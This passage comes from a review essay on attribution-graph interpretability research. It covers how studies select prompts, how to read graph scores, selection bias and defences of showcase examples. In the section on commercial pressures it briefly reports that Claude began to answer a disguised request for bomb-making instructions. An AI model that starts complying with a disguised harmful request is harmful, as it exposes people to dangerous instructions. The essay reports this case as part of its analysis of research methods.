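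The multiple-choice question now has a partial explanation. As hypothesized in the earlier paper, certain heads attend to an option with active "correct answer" features. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the text requires a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening those features on option (B) and injecting them into (A) or (C), and report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

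But the original question was how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The new graph suggests that the "correct answer" features arise from a combination of features for the year and features for the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because error nodes obscure the inputs from other words. With the attention problem solved, the remaining obstacle is reconstruction error, which hides the most interesting step.

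The study also revisits the companion paper's French antonym prompt, in which a crucial step depended on attention. When the researchers inhibited features for "opposite", Haiku suggested French synonyms of "small" instead of the word for "large". The study does not return to the garbled request or the twelve "during" prompts, whose failures have other causes.

One new example shows how a graph without attention can mislead. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that mark the statement as true or false receive strong input from features on the word "banana". Those inputs differ slightly, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. The important difference is which attention heads carry them. One set of heads responds when the colour fits the fruit, and another when it doesn't. Without information about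 the heads, a reader could easily have mistaken the "banana" features for the explanation.

### The same head in ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues warn that they label each head by its role on the prompt they are studying and don't expect it to have only that role on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested this by examining individual heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad range of text.

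Luger and colleagues could not fully explain the head that earlier work had linked to choosing answers. None of the passages that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. It seems to have a more general role, helping the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what the model is about to mention. It does something similar when the model classifies the sentiment of a passage or follows a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think these may all be versions of one behaviour but are not fully convinced, and they say they are "nowhere near a complete description" of the head.

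Their finding is consistent with the explanation of the World War II prompt, but changes how to interpret it. The head that seemed specific to multiple-choice questions is probably a general mechanism that happens to be useful for answering them. The original prompt could not have shown this because it contained only one of the head's uses.

Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, "1" and the remaining three digits, and another head connects them. Its behaviour on individual examples suggested that it covered the whole range. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, they found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a cut-off they can't explain. As with the addition grids, running the whole class of inputs revealed a limit that was not visible in individual examples.

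Luger and colleagues say they chose this head because its behaviours separate cleanly. They also studied a head whose behaviour was less clear-cut. They tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, when only four were. In 98% of them, the country's name drew more on the foreign city than on any of the others. But many ordinary passages that activated the head did not clearly fit this pattern. Researchers can therefore have a high success rate on prompts written to test a hypothesis and still poorly understand what a component usually does.

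### No new success rate

Neither Anthropic study reports what share of prompts the improved method can explain. Kamath and colleagues describe their case studies as first attempts and don't say how many prompts they tried. Luger and colleagues study attention heads rather than whole graphs, and write that researchers still don't know how to break attention layers into simple features the way they can with MLP layers.

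The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University took a different approach to the same problem. They trained replacements for attention layers as well as MLP layers, so that graphs can contain nodes for attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting an attention node shows the pairs of features that explain why it attends from one position to another. The announcement gives no success rate, and it illustrates the tool with the Dallas prompt, which had already been traced successfully without attention nodes.

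The new nodes may also mean that readers again have to recombine features by hand, as with the features for "during". Luger and colleagues point out that this type of replacement splits some attention behaviours, including the copying in the Aunt Sally prompt, across many separate features.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes the more drastic step of training the model further to make its attention sparser. In ten pruned graphs from four tasks, 90% of the attention effects could be accounted for with 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2, an older open model. Having fewer parts to inspect should make the graphs easier to read, but these figures don't measure whether anyone understood them. The retrained model's simpler attention patterns also may not show how the original model worked.

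Explaining attention would not rescue every prompt on which attention was a problem. Suppose that 25 out of 100 prompts gave a satisfying graph, and that attention contributed to the failure of 50 others. If 30 of those 50 also failed because of error nodes or some other problem, fully explaining attention would raise the success rate from 25% to 45%, not 75%. The World War II prompt would be among the 30.

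The rate could also fall with a newer method, even for prompts that gave clear graphs in March 2025. To make attention traceable, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a set of sparse autoencoders that describe the model's internal state at each layer. Effects that pass through MLP layers are therefore no longer linear, and the researchers warn that those parts of a graph may become uninterpretable or apply only to the specific prompt. They accepted this because the alternatives they tried produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

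## How later studies chose their prompts

The March 2025 methods paper already contains a random sample of prompts. To measure how well their transcoders worked, Ameisen and colleagues drew short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books. They kept a passage only if the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, because they considered very confident predictions "boring". They then computed graphs for 260 of these passages.

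The five passages in the appendix look very different from showcase prompts. Three seem to come from patents. In one of these, the model completes "the optical fiber 104 is optically" with "coupled". A fourth passage reads like film dialogue, and the model completes "Good" with "luck". An explanation of "coupled" should include the fact that the word often follows "optically" in technical writing, but it is harder to say what else it should contain than it is for the Dallas prompt.

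The filters exclude wrong predictions, so the sample's graphs can't explain errors. The filters also exclude very confident predictions, such as Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt. Within those limits, the sample is a random draw from a defined class of prompts, which is needed to estimate a success rate. But Ameisen and colleagues used it only for automatic measurements and don't report how many of the 260 graphs a person could explain.

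On passages sampled in the same way, they found that the replacement model chose the same token as the original 50% of the time. That test left out the error corrections that every graph includes, so the 50% is not a success rate for graphs. A graph may be readable even if the uncorrected model would have chosen a different token, and a match doesn't guarantee a readable graph.

### What the graph scores measure

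The completeness and replacement scores measure the graphs themselves. Both depend on how much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes.

To calculate them, the researchers ignore whether edges are positive or negative and scale the edges into each node so that their strengths add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. Every path, followed backwards, ends at a prompt token or an error node, because only these have no inputs. If *T* is the total influence of the tokens and *E* is that of the error nodes, then

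replacement score = *T* / (*T* + *E*).

The completeness score depends on each node's direct inputs instead. If *wᵢ* is the influence of node *i* (1 for the output itself) and *eᵢ* is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

completeness score = Σ *wᵢ*(1 − *eᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*.

Suppose a graph is a simple chain from a token to the output, and each node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80 for a chain of any length. The replacement score falls as the chain gets longer, because each step loses 20% of the influence to errors. It is 0.8² = 0.64 for two steps and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 for five.

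For the transcoder with 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues list a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Both scores are for a single linked graph. Its name, "uspto-telephone", suggests the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". (The USPTO is the US patent office.) That prompt comes from the curated collection. The averages over the random sample appear only in a chart. The researchers call their linked graphs representative, so the averages may be similar, but it would be misleading to quote 0.80 and 0.61 as typical results for ordinary text.

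A graph of the same prompt made with a separate transcoder for each layer scores 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement. If the paths were longer, we would expect this small drop in completeness and large drop in replacement.

Neither score measures whether a person understood anything. A feature counts in full even if nobody can tell what it stands for. Researchers could, for example, use all of the model's own neurons as nodes. The neurons reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the graph would have no error nodes and would score 1 on both measures, but it might be impossible to read. Pruning less has a similar but smaller effect, making a graph more complete but leaving more to interpret.

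The scores can also conflict with other automatic measures. In their Neuronpedia review of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe training GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. This reduced their measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. If one automatic measure of accuracy can improve while another gets worse, neither is a safe substitute for counting the graphs that people can explain.

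### Examples released with the tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced free software that let other researchers make graphs for prompts they chose themselves, along with an interactive website hosted by Neuronpedia. It gives two examples of behaviours that the developers had studied in small open models, multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations. Anthropic had covered both in its own case studies two months earlier. The announcement says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps but mentions no prompts on which the tools failed.

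Anthropic also released some graphs that its researchers "haven't yet analyzed", as inspiration for others. Someone still chose the prompts, but could not have selected these graphs for readability, because nobody had tried to read them. If another group reported on all of them, including those it couldn't make sense of, its results would avoid the bias toward readable graphs that affects the published case studies.

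The August 2025 review had a wider range of examples, because several groups had by then rebuilt the method. Some of its prompts closely resemble the originals, such as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and a French prompt for the opposite of "small". Others come from earlier research on the same models. Researchers at Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number must be above 11. Another group had already studied this behaviour in GPT-2 by other means, so researchers could compare the new graph with a known result.

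Lindsey and colleagues report several untidy findings. In the graph about the war, one feature promotes even numbers when the first year is odd, which doesn't help the model find a later year. When a model needs a rhyme for "bent", it seems to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated rhyme feature. The researchers don't know whether the model works this way or the transcoder has split one feature into several.

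They write that the replications reproduced "many" of the original findings, with some parts that nobody could interpret and some pieces missing. They also report that "in many cases" there are too many error nodes to trace the important steps. They give no count for either statement, so a reader can't tell whether error nodes prevent tracing in one graph in ten or in most of them. Users had generated 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by then, but that number measures how much people used the tool, not how often they found an explanation.

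### Starting from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what models can do. Researchers who take their prompts from a benchmark can't favour prompts they expect to be easy to trace, because other people wrote the tasks for another purpose. They can still discard cases later, so how they filter the prompts matters as much as where the prompts came from.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why models fail on realistic tasks. They collected wrong answers by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (work by AI agents), MATH (mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming). They used all of EvalPlus and random samples of the other three.

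Their graphs use the model's internal states at each token and layer as nodes, rather than features as in Anthropic's graphs, so the researchers didn't need to train a transcoder or label anything. This let them analyse much longer prompts. The GAIA2 cases average 12,374 tokens, whereas prompts in the original case studies stayed below about a hundred.

For each wrong answer, the researchers looked for the earliest token at which the model left a correct path. Four language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers kept a case only if they could find an alternative token that put the model back on a correct path, and if the model had given the wrong token at least about 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

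Most failures did not pass these filters:

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share kept | Cases kept (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 55 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 51 |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37 |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 53 |
| Total | 926 | 21.2% | 196 |

Even if the researchers had explained every case they kept, they would have explained only about a fifth of the failures they collected. This figure is close to Anthropic's "about a quarter" but measures something different, because the researchers discarded most cases before anyone tried to interpret a graph.

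The filter gives a rough idea of how often the interesting behaviour doesn't come down to one crucial token, which is one of the difficulties on Anthropic's list. The idea is only rough because a case could also drop out if the model's preference was too weak or if no single replacement rescued the answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used looser rules, but they preferred clean cases.

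They then sorted the remaining cases by explanation. For each case, they made a heat map showing how much each word of the input favoured the wrong token. In one example, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest model still predicts a comma. The heat map shows that the word "commas" in the instruction did not make a comma less likely in this model, though it did in a larger one.

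When the heat map explained nothing, the researchers labelled the case "NC-IA" ("No Clue from Input Attribution") and relied on the attribution graph. The number of NC-IA cases is therefore a count of the heat map's failures rather than the graph's successes. The graph explained only the NC-IA cases that were also labelled "M-AG" ("Manifested by Attribution Graph").

On three of the benchmarks, the heat map alone was enough in most cases, so little of the success was due to the graphs. On MATH, a substantial share of cases remained unexplained even with the graph. In one of them, the model had calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is roughly 1.4, but for the next digit it ranked 0 above the correct 1. Tan and colleagues think explaining such an error would require tracing individual neurons, which their graphs don't show.

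Whether a graph counts as successful depends heavily on the standard used, as their main example of a success shows. The user asked the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" where it should have opened a bracket. According to the graph, support for the bracket more than doubled at layer 16 and overtook support for "First", but later layers added more to "First" until it led again.

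This shows where in the model the wrong word gained its lead, but not why the later layers favoured it. In the prompt, "First" comes straight after the request, so the model was probably still copying, which a reader can guess from the text without any graph. Under a stricter standard of explanation, the case might count as a partial success at best.

In all of these cases, the model itself had failed. Anthropic's case studies mostly concern correct answers, so the two sets of results complement each other. They are harder to combine because no one has applied the same kind of graph to both.

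#### When nobody has to read the graph

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of illegible graphs by analysing them with software. The researchers took programming tasks from MBPP, an existing set of basic Python exercises, and made equivalent tasks in Java and C++. They had a small open model, Gemma-2-2B-it, write the solutions, then computed an attribution graph for each line of code and summarised each graph's shape in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

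A classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether a line was correct. He and colleagues report that it did so better than methods based on the model's outputs or general internal states, and that changing particular nodes could repair faulty code. They also plot the total number of active features, whose average differs between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. The two groups therefore overlap a great deal on this measure, and the classifier has to combine it with many others.

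A graph full of error nodes could help the classifier even if a human reader would give up on it. One of the classifier's inputs is the influence of error nodes relative to features, and the researchers expect a high value to indicate a faulty line.

The result doesn't show that anyone understood how the model writes code. It also depends on labels from another language model, GPT-4o, rather than from running the programs. If GPT-4o tends to misjudge certain kinds of code, the classifier may have learned to repeat its mistakes. Still, predicting correctness is a standard the method can clearly fail, unlike "satisfying insight".

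### Reporting the search

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) give the most informative account of a search. In *DifFRACT*, they adapted attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that turns a written prompt into a picture in four steps. They call their search exploratory and report that they inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and examined 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded.

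Like Anthropic's precautions, this rule doesn't prevent selection by legibility, since a graph that gives researchers no ideas is probably one that nobody could read. But readers know roughly how many graphs the researchers built to find their case studies, unlike for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main text doesn't give the number of graphs they kept, which readers would need to work out how often a graph led to a testable idea.

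Mazur and colleagues also designed their tests to limit bias. In ten experiments, annotators compared pictures made with and without an intervention and chose from a fixed list of answers, without knowing which pictures came from the intervention. Several of the results are negative or mixed. For example, in one graph, a feature active on the word "dog" appeared to suppress features for cats, but inverting it on prompts about dogs produced no cats in 36 attempts. The researchers had predicted this because other features also represent the dog. When they suppressed those features as well, a cat appeared in 36.1% of pictures, though they note that they also changed the strength of the intervention.

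Another experiment tested whether the graph was needed. The model tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three others, and compared several ways of choosing the three. The pictures had the requested colour 82.1% of the time when the three were chosen from the graph, and 76.7% of the time when they were chosen only because they were often active at the same time as the red feature. The difference was not statistically significant.

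The graph-based choice destroyed the object in 13.8% of pictures, compared with 21.7% for the other choice. But it destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures when the prompt asked for a blue one. None of the Anthropic case studies reports such a comparison, so their successful interventions don't show that a simpler method would have failed.

For one question, the researchers used every graph in a fixed set of 80, one at each of the four steps for 20 pairs of a prompt and a feature that they had chosen. The average share of influence that came from the written prompt fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and the share was lower at the last step than at the first for all 20 pairs. Software did the averaging, as with Anthropic's 200 harmful prompts. The finding supports a general claim about the model's behaviour over time but provides little evidence about how often people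 can explain individual graphs.

#### One hundred capitals and a thousand snippets

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu had a language model label and group the features in graphs of Gemma-2-2B. They tested their system on two-step questions about capitals, as in the ADAG and probe prompting papers. They wrote 100 of these questions. Fifty each had a different US state as the intermediate step, and the other 50 had a country.

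The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand. Two contained relevant features that the system had missed, and one had none left after pruning. Their check separates failures of the system from failures of the graph, and it implies that 99 graphs contained features for the intermediate step.

Unlike the Dallas case study, this result covers a whole class of prompts, including questions that the model answered wrongly. Switching off the intermediate group generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activity raised it. The labels call for some caution because the annotating model was given the question and the most likely answers, which may have helped it recognise "Texas". The effects of the interventions make it unlikely that this explains the whole result.

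The system did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier studies had found. The researchers also compared its groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model could match the system's groups to the right features and text at least as easily as the human ones. But people had already annotated those graphs, so the set probably favours graphs that made sense to someone.

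Patel and colleagues then searched without a question in mind. They collected 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, using rules to avoid passages whose next word was too predictable or too common. Their system annotated all the graphs, and another language model rated how interesting each one was. The researchers reviewed the top 10 and found two worth presenting.

In one of the two, the text says that a highway begins to follow "the North", and the model continues with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the passage doesn't mention water, and a longer continuation reads "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so features for rivers could make "Fork" more likely even without planning.

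Finding the two published examples took a search through 1,000 prompts, and readers rarely learn how much searching other case studies required. These counts don't give the method's success rate. Nobody read 990 of the graphs, some of which may have had clear but dull explanations, and the 10 that were read were the most promising.

### The studies side by side

The table covers only a selection of papers, so it can't show how common any practice is in the field. The numbers are hard to compare, mainly because each row uses a different standard, as the last column shows.

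| Study | Source of prompts and filters | Number tried | Failures reported | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, random sample | Passages from the Pile; next token predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | 260 graphs | No count of unreadable graphs | Automatic scores |
| Anthropic, software release | Examples chosen by the developers | Two behaviours named, plus graphs not yet analysed | None in the announcement | None stated |
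| Lindsey and colleagues, Neuronpedia review | Examples chosen by several groups, some adapted from earlier studies | Not stated for the examples | Types of failure, without counts | Graphs that seem sensible and, in some cases, pass interventions |
| Tan and colleagues | Wrong answers on four benchmarks; one replaced token must restore a correct path | 926 failures, about 196 kept | Unexplained cases, a substantial share of those from MATH | Researchers can see the cause in a heat map or graph |
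| He and colleagues | MBPP programming tasks, with Java and C++ versions | One graph per line of code | Errors in prediction, not unreadable graphs | A classifier predicts whether the line is correct |
| Mazur and colleagues, case studies | Features found by browsing or by comparing prompts | About 150 graphs | Negative results and failed interventions | The graph suggests a testable hypothesis |
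| Patel and colleagues, capitals | One template, covering 50 states and 50 countries | 100 graphs | Three, each with a cause | The system finds a group for the intermediate step |
| Patel and colleagues, Wikipedia | Short passages; very predictable and very common next words removed | 1,000 graphs, 10 reviewed by people | Eight of the 10 not presented | The researchers find the graph interesting |

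## Why successes are shown, and the defence of chosen examples

Lindsey and colleagues say they selected case studies that illuminate noteworthy mechanisms, and that they largely focused on the "interesting" parts of each computation. Those are ordinary aims for a scientific paper, but they don't explain why the paper gives only an approximate figure and a list of typical problems for the roughly three-quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight. The papers document some of the pressures that favour clear graphs, but others have to be inferred.

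### Pressures that favour clear graphs

The best-documented reason for showing successes is the need to communicate clearly. Lindsey and colleagues write that they often present "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" for the sake of clarity. Ameisen and colleagues say they showed Haiku's addition graph instead of the smaller model's because its patterns were clearer. Ease of explanation probably also influenced which prompts became case studies, but the researchers don't say so.

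A mechanism also has to seem worth describing. In their Neuronpedia review, Lindsey and colleagues say that the mechanisms found in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Researchers might never diagram a dull mechanism, even if it is more common than an exciting one.

Messy graphs also take time. Patel and colleagues describe labelling features as labour-intensive, and even a successful graph takes one to two hours to understand. Nobody has reported how long the Anthropic researchers spent on the unsuccessful ones. If a failed graph took just as long, a success rate of one in four would mean three to six hours of fruitless reading for each success. Training a cross-layer transcoder is also expensive, and Ameisen and colleagues expect to spread that cost over the circuits they find with it. The labour and expense are documented, but it is an inference that they discouraged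 anyone from reporting failures.

Anthropic may also have a commercial interest. It sells access to the kind of model it studied, and customers and regulators might find a model more acceptable if they believed its makers could understand it. No published evidence shows that this interest affected the choice of prompts. Several case studies are unflattering to Claude, which misdescribes how it adds, attributes a famous paper to the wrong person, and begins to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. These cases make the method look good, so a commercial interest could still have favoured them. But Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits, and write that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

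Both papers appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its own work. A journal's reviewers might have asked how many prompts the team tried and how many failed, though this is speculation. Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people for reviewing an early version before publication. Some worked at Anthropic, but others were outsiders, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Yaniv Nikankin and Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the "bag of heuristics" study of arithmetic.

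Early readers can't delay publication as a journal's reviewers can, and their comments are not public. But peer review doesn't guarantee that a paper will report how many failures there were either, since much of the research that earlier critics accused of cherry-picking had passed it. Deliberate concealment is also unlikely, because the team stated before the first of its ten case studies that most of its prompts gave no satisfying insight.

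### Earlier warnings

Concern about hand-picked examples is older than attribution graphs. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples. They wrote that researchers too often assumed, without checking, that an example represented the phenomenon it illustrated. They also warned that inspecting images by eye can lead to cherry-picking, intentional or not.

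They describe a case, which they credit to Ferenc Huszár, in which an example misleads unintentionally. Suppose a neuron in an image model responds to random visual noise. A method that computes the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron most strongly. Anyone who saw only the square would misunderstand what the neuron responds to.

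Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem in an early language model. They chose a neuron and looked at the sentences in a large dataset that activated it most. These seemed to share a consistent pattern, but such a pattern can be illusory, partly because common text datasets cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The researchers therefore recommend using several datasets.

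This warning applies to the labels in attribution graphs, which also come from passages that activate a feature. The mislabelled addition features show that the risk is real. The Anthropic team must have known about it, because Adam Pearce is an author of the BERT study and of both March 2025 papers. Martin Wattenberg, another author of the BERT study, was one of the early readers.

Almost three years before the 2025 case studies, Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and colleagues made the criticism that best fits them. Their survey of interpretability research, *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They accept that individual successes can illustrate a method or provide specific insights. They object to *evaluating* a method by its best performance, because they think this can lead people to overestimate the method and lead the field to favour methods that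 can't explain complex processes.

The second harm could occur even if every author were candid about failures. Suppose one method explains the Dallas prompt well but fails on most others, while a second gives rough but useful explanations of half of all prompts. If researchers compare the two by their best diagrams, they will develop the first. Räuker and colleagues also ask researchers to state explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases. Lindsey and colleagues did so, but they did not use the randomly or adversarially chosen tests that Räuker and colleagues also request.

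### Criticism since 2025

Much of the recent criticism of attribution graphs concerns missing attention, error nodes and the limits of a single prompt. The choice of prompts has been discussed less, although Maar and colleagues made the related point that the evidence for planning consisted of a few persuasive examples. Several broader papers on interpretability also propose standards that would be hard to meet with showcase prompts.

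*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to Leavitt and Morcos's argument and says that causal and mechanistic research comes closer to their standard, because its hypotheses are more often weakly to moderately falsifiable. But a claim that researchers could use for debugging would also need clear criteria for success and failure. This requirement applies to hypotheses rather than prompts, but "satisfying insight" would not meet it.

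*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits, with one item for whether the result is "not cherry-picked" and another for whether it holds on new data. The auditor must mark an item as unmet if the evidence for it is missing or unclear. The paper's worked example, which is a toy circuit rather than an attribution graph, passes the cherry-picking item. Under the same rule, a case study whose authors call their examples a biased sample would be very unlikely to pass that item.

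Another audit, in *Position* (2026), covers ten interpretability papers as part of an argument that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. The ten include two earlier Anthropic papers but neither of the March 2025 papers.

A study of counterfactual explanations suggests that readers can't count on detecting selection. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed an automated decision, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan. There may be many such changes, so whoever provides the explanation can choose among them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that a cherry-picked explanation can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under strong transparency assumptions. Reproducing the stated procedure doesn't prove that nobody discarded alternatives, and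 the same is true of attribution graphs. Someone with access to Haiku and its transcoder could recompute the Dallas graph exactly without learning which prompts the researchers had tried before it.

### The microscope and the existence proof

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the method because it usually fails, since a microscope that gave a clear image of only one slide in four could still have revealed that cells exist.

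Some details in an attribution graph may also come from the transcoders rather than the original model. According to the Neuronpedia review, transcoders can "shatter" the model's geometric structures. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix, but attribution graphs for addition mostly show separate lookup features for different combinations of digits. The reviewers explain that training encourages transcoders to preserve information but not geometry. More graphs made the same way might all miss the same structure, however clear each one looked. Researchers need to compare the graphs with results from other methods to find such artefacts.

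The second defence is that existence proofs don't need a random sample. This is correct, but their value depends on what people doubted beforehand. Evidence that language models plan ahead was limited in early 2025, so one well-tested couplet could reasonably change a reader's mind. Researchers had already found evidence of two-step recall, so the Dallas graph did less to establish that it exists and mainly showed the intermediate steps in more detail.

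### Description before measurement

Lindsey and colleagues also argue that interpretability is a "pre-paradigmatic" field still looking for the right concepts. They point out that descriptive work in biology prepared the way for many conceptual breakthroughs. The Neuronpedia review makes a similar case for looking at the data before testing hypotheses, and cites the careful cataloguing of finch beaks.

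Critics accept much of this defence. Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition essential as a starting point, and Räuker and colleagues want exploratory research to continue. It would be unreasonable to demand precise measurements before anyone knows what to measure.

But the finches are an awkward example for defending selected successes. A catalogue of beaks is useful because it records how birds vary, including those that don't fit the naturalist's expectations. A naturalist who kept only the beaks that were easy to explain would have a much poorer basis for a theory. Descriptive research can also include simple counts, and researchers don't need a mature theory of neural networks to record how many prompts they tried.

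The defence that the field is young also weakens as the field develops. In August 2025, the Neuronpedia review described existing "microscopes" as imperfect but sufficient to answer many important questions. Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the original case studies, co-wrote that assessment. If the tools are ready for practical use, readers can reasonably ask how often they work.

### What interventions can protect against

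The remaining defence is that researchers test each case with interventions, however they chose it. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results generally agreed qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations. An interpretation that passes such a test deserves more confidence than one that only looks plausible.

Researchers can also be selective in how they intervene. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain themselves, warns that choosing where to intervene by the size of the effect biases the test that follows. For the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that suppressed the output most. That choice probably exaggerates the size of the effects, but it is less likely to explain why suppressing different boxes changed different parts of the answer.

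The antonym study is a more convincing test. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym in the right language each time. They had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, a strength they call unnatural, but the change began to take effect at about four times normal strength in all three languages. That similarity across languages would be surprising if the intervention were simply disrupting the model.

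Even a perfect set of interventions would provide no information about the prompts that the researchers gave up on.

### From "in this example" to "routinely"

The existence-proof defence covers the Dallas case study, where Lindsey and colleagues claim evidence of two-step reasoning "in this example", but not their claim in the introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses intermediate steps. In their review of related work, they also note that other researchers found two-step recall was not always present, and they describe this as consistent with their results.

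The word "routinely" may still be accurate. Several other case studies contain intermediate steps, and the researchers say they found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they investigated. But an intermediate step helps make a graph interesting enough to publish, so the published cases may overrepresent graphs that have one.

The paper handles another general claim better. To find out how widely Haiku shares features across languages, the researchers collected paragraphs on diverse topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. If *A* is the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and *B* is the corresponding set for its translation, their measure of overlap is

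|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

or the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the middle layers were less tied to a particular language than those at either end, and Haiku shared more features across languages than the smaller model did.

This experiment supports a claim about a general tendency because the paragraphs did not have to produce readable graphs. It provides much broader evidence than the three antonym prompts, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the shared features in the same way in every language.

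### Surprise without preregistration

Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance. Their "subjective answer is yes", though they say they did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison.

Researchers who already have the right hypothesis can often test it with simpler tools than an attribution graph. The total work is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the effort of testing each one. When the correct mechanism is hard to guess, reading a likely mechanism directly from a graph could save a great deal of effort.

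Many of the results surprised the researchers. They had expected improvisation in the rhyming couplet, for example. Their surprise makes it less likely that they read their expectations into the graph. But people tend to misremember what they expected, which is why preregistration requires them to write down their predictions first. In a blinded comparison, one group could have proposed mechanisms with the graphs and another without them, and judges could have assessed the proposals without knowing which group wrote them.

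A surprising explanation also needs stronger evidence than an expected one. If *p* is the probability that an explanation is correct before testing, *a* the chance that a correct explanation passes the test, and *b* the chance that a wrong one passes, then the probability that an explanation is correct after passing is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a correct explanation passes a test 90% of the time and an incorrect one passes 20% of the time. An explanation with a 50% chance of being correct before the test would have an 82% chance after passing, but one that started at 10% would reach only 33%. If surprising results are more likely to become case studies, the published collection may contain more mistakes than readers would expect from its successful tests. Repeated tests with different predictions would reduce this risk, and the couplet explanation received several.

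### A medical graph as evidence of understanding

When other writers reuse a showcase example, their readers may not see the original caveats. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use the preeclampsia graph in a philosophical argument about whether language models understand. They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis. They argue that a high benchmark score is not enough, because the model may depend on shortcuts that fail on an unusual patient, and that the doctor needs to know something about how the model produced its answer.

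Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing when its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that reflects the relevant facts well enough to justify trust. In the medical example, the model could have linked the words of the prompt directly to "visual disturbances", or recognised preeclampsia and then recalled another symptom. They conclude from the graph and the inhibition experiment that it took the second route.

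The table compares the original caveats with the philosophers' account of the case.

| Caveat from Lindsey and colleagues | Treatment by Queloz and Beckmann |
|---|---|
| The graph only approximates the model and contains error nodes | Kept, in a footnote |
| "Preeclampsia" is a label for a group of features | Kept, and used in their argument |
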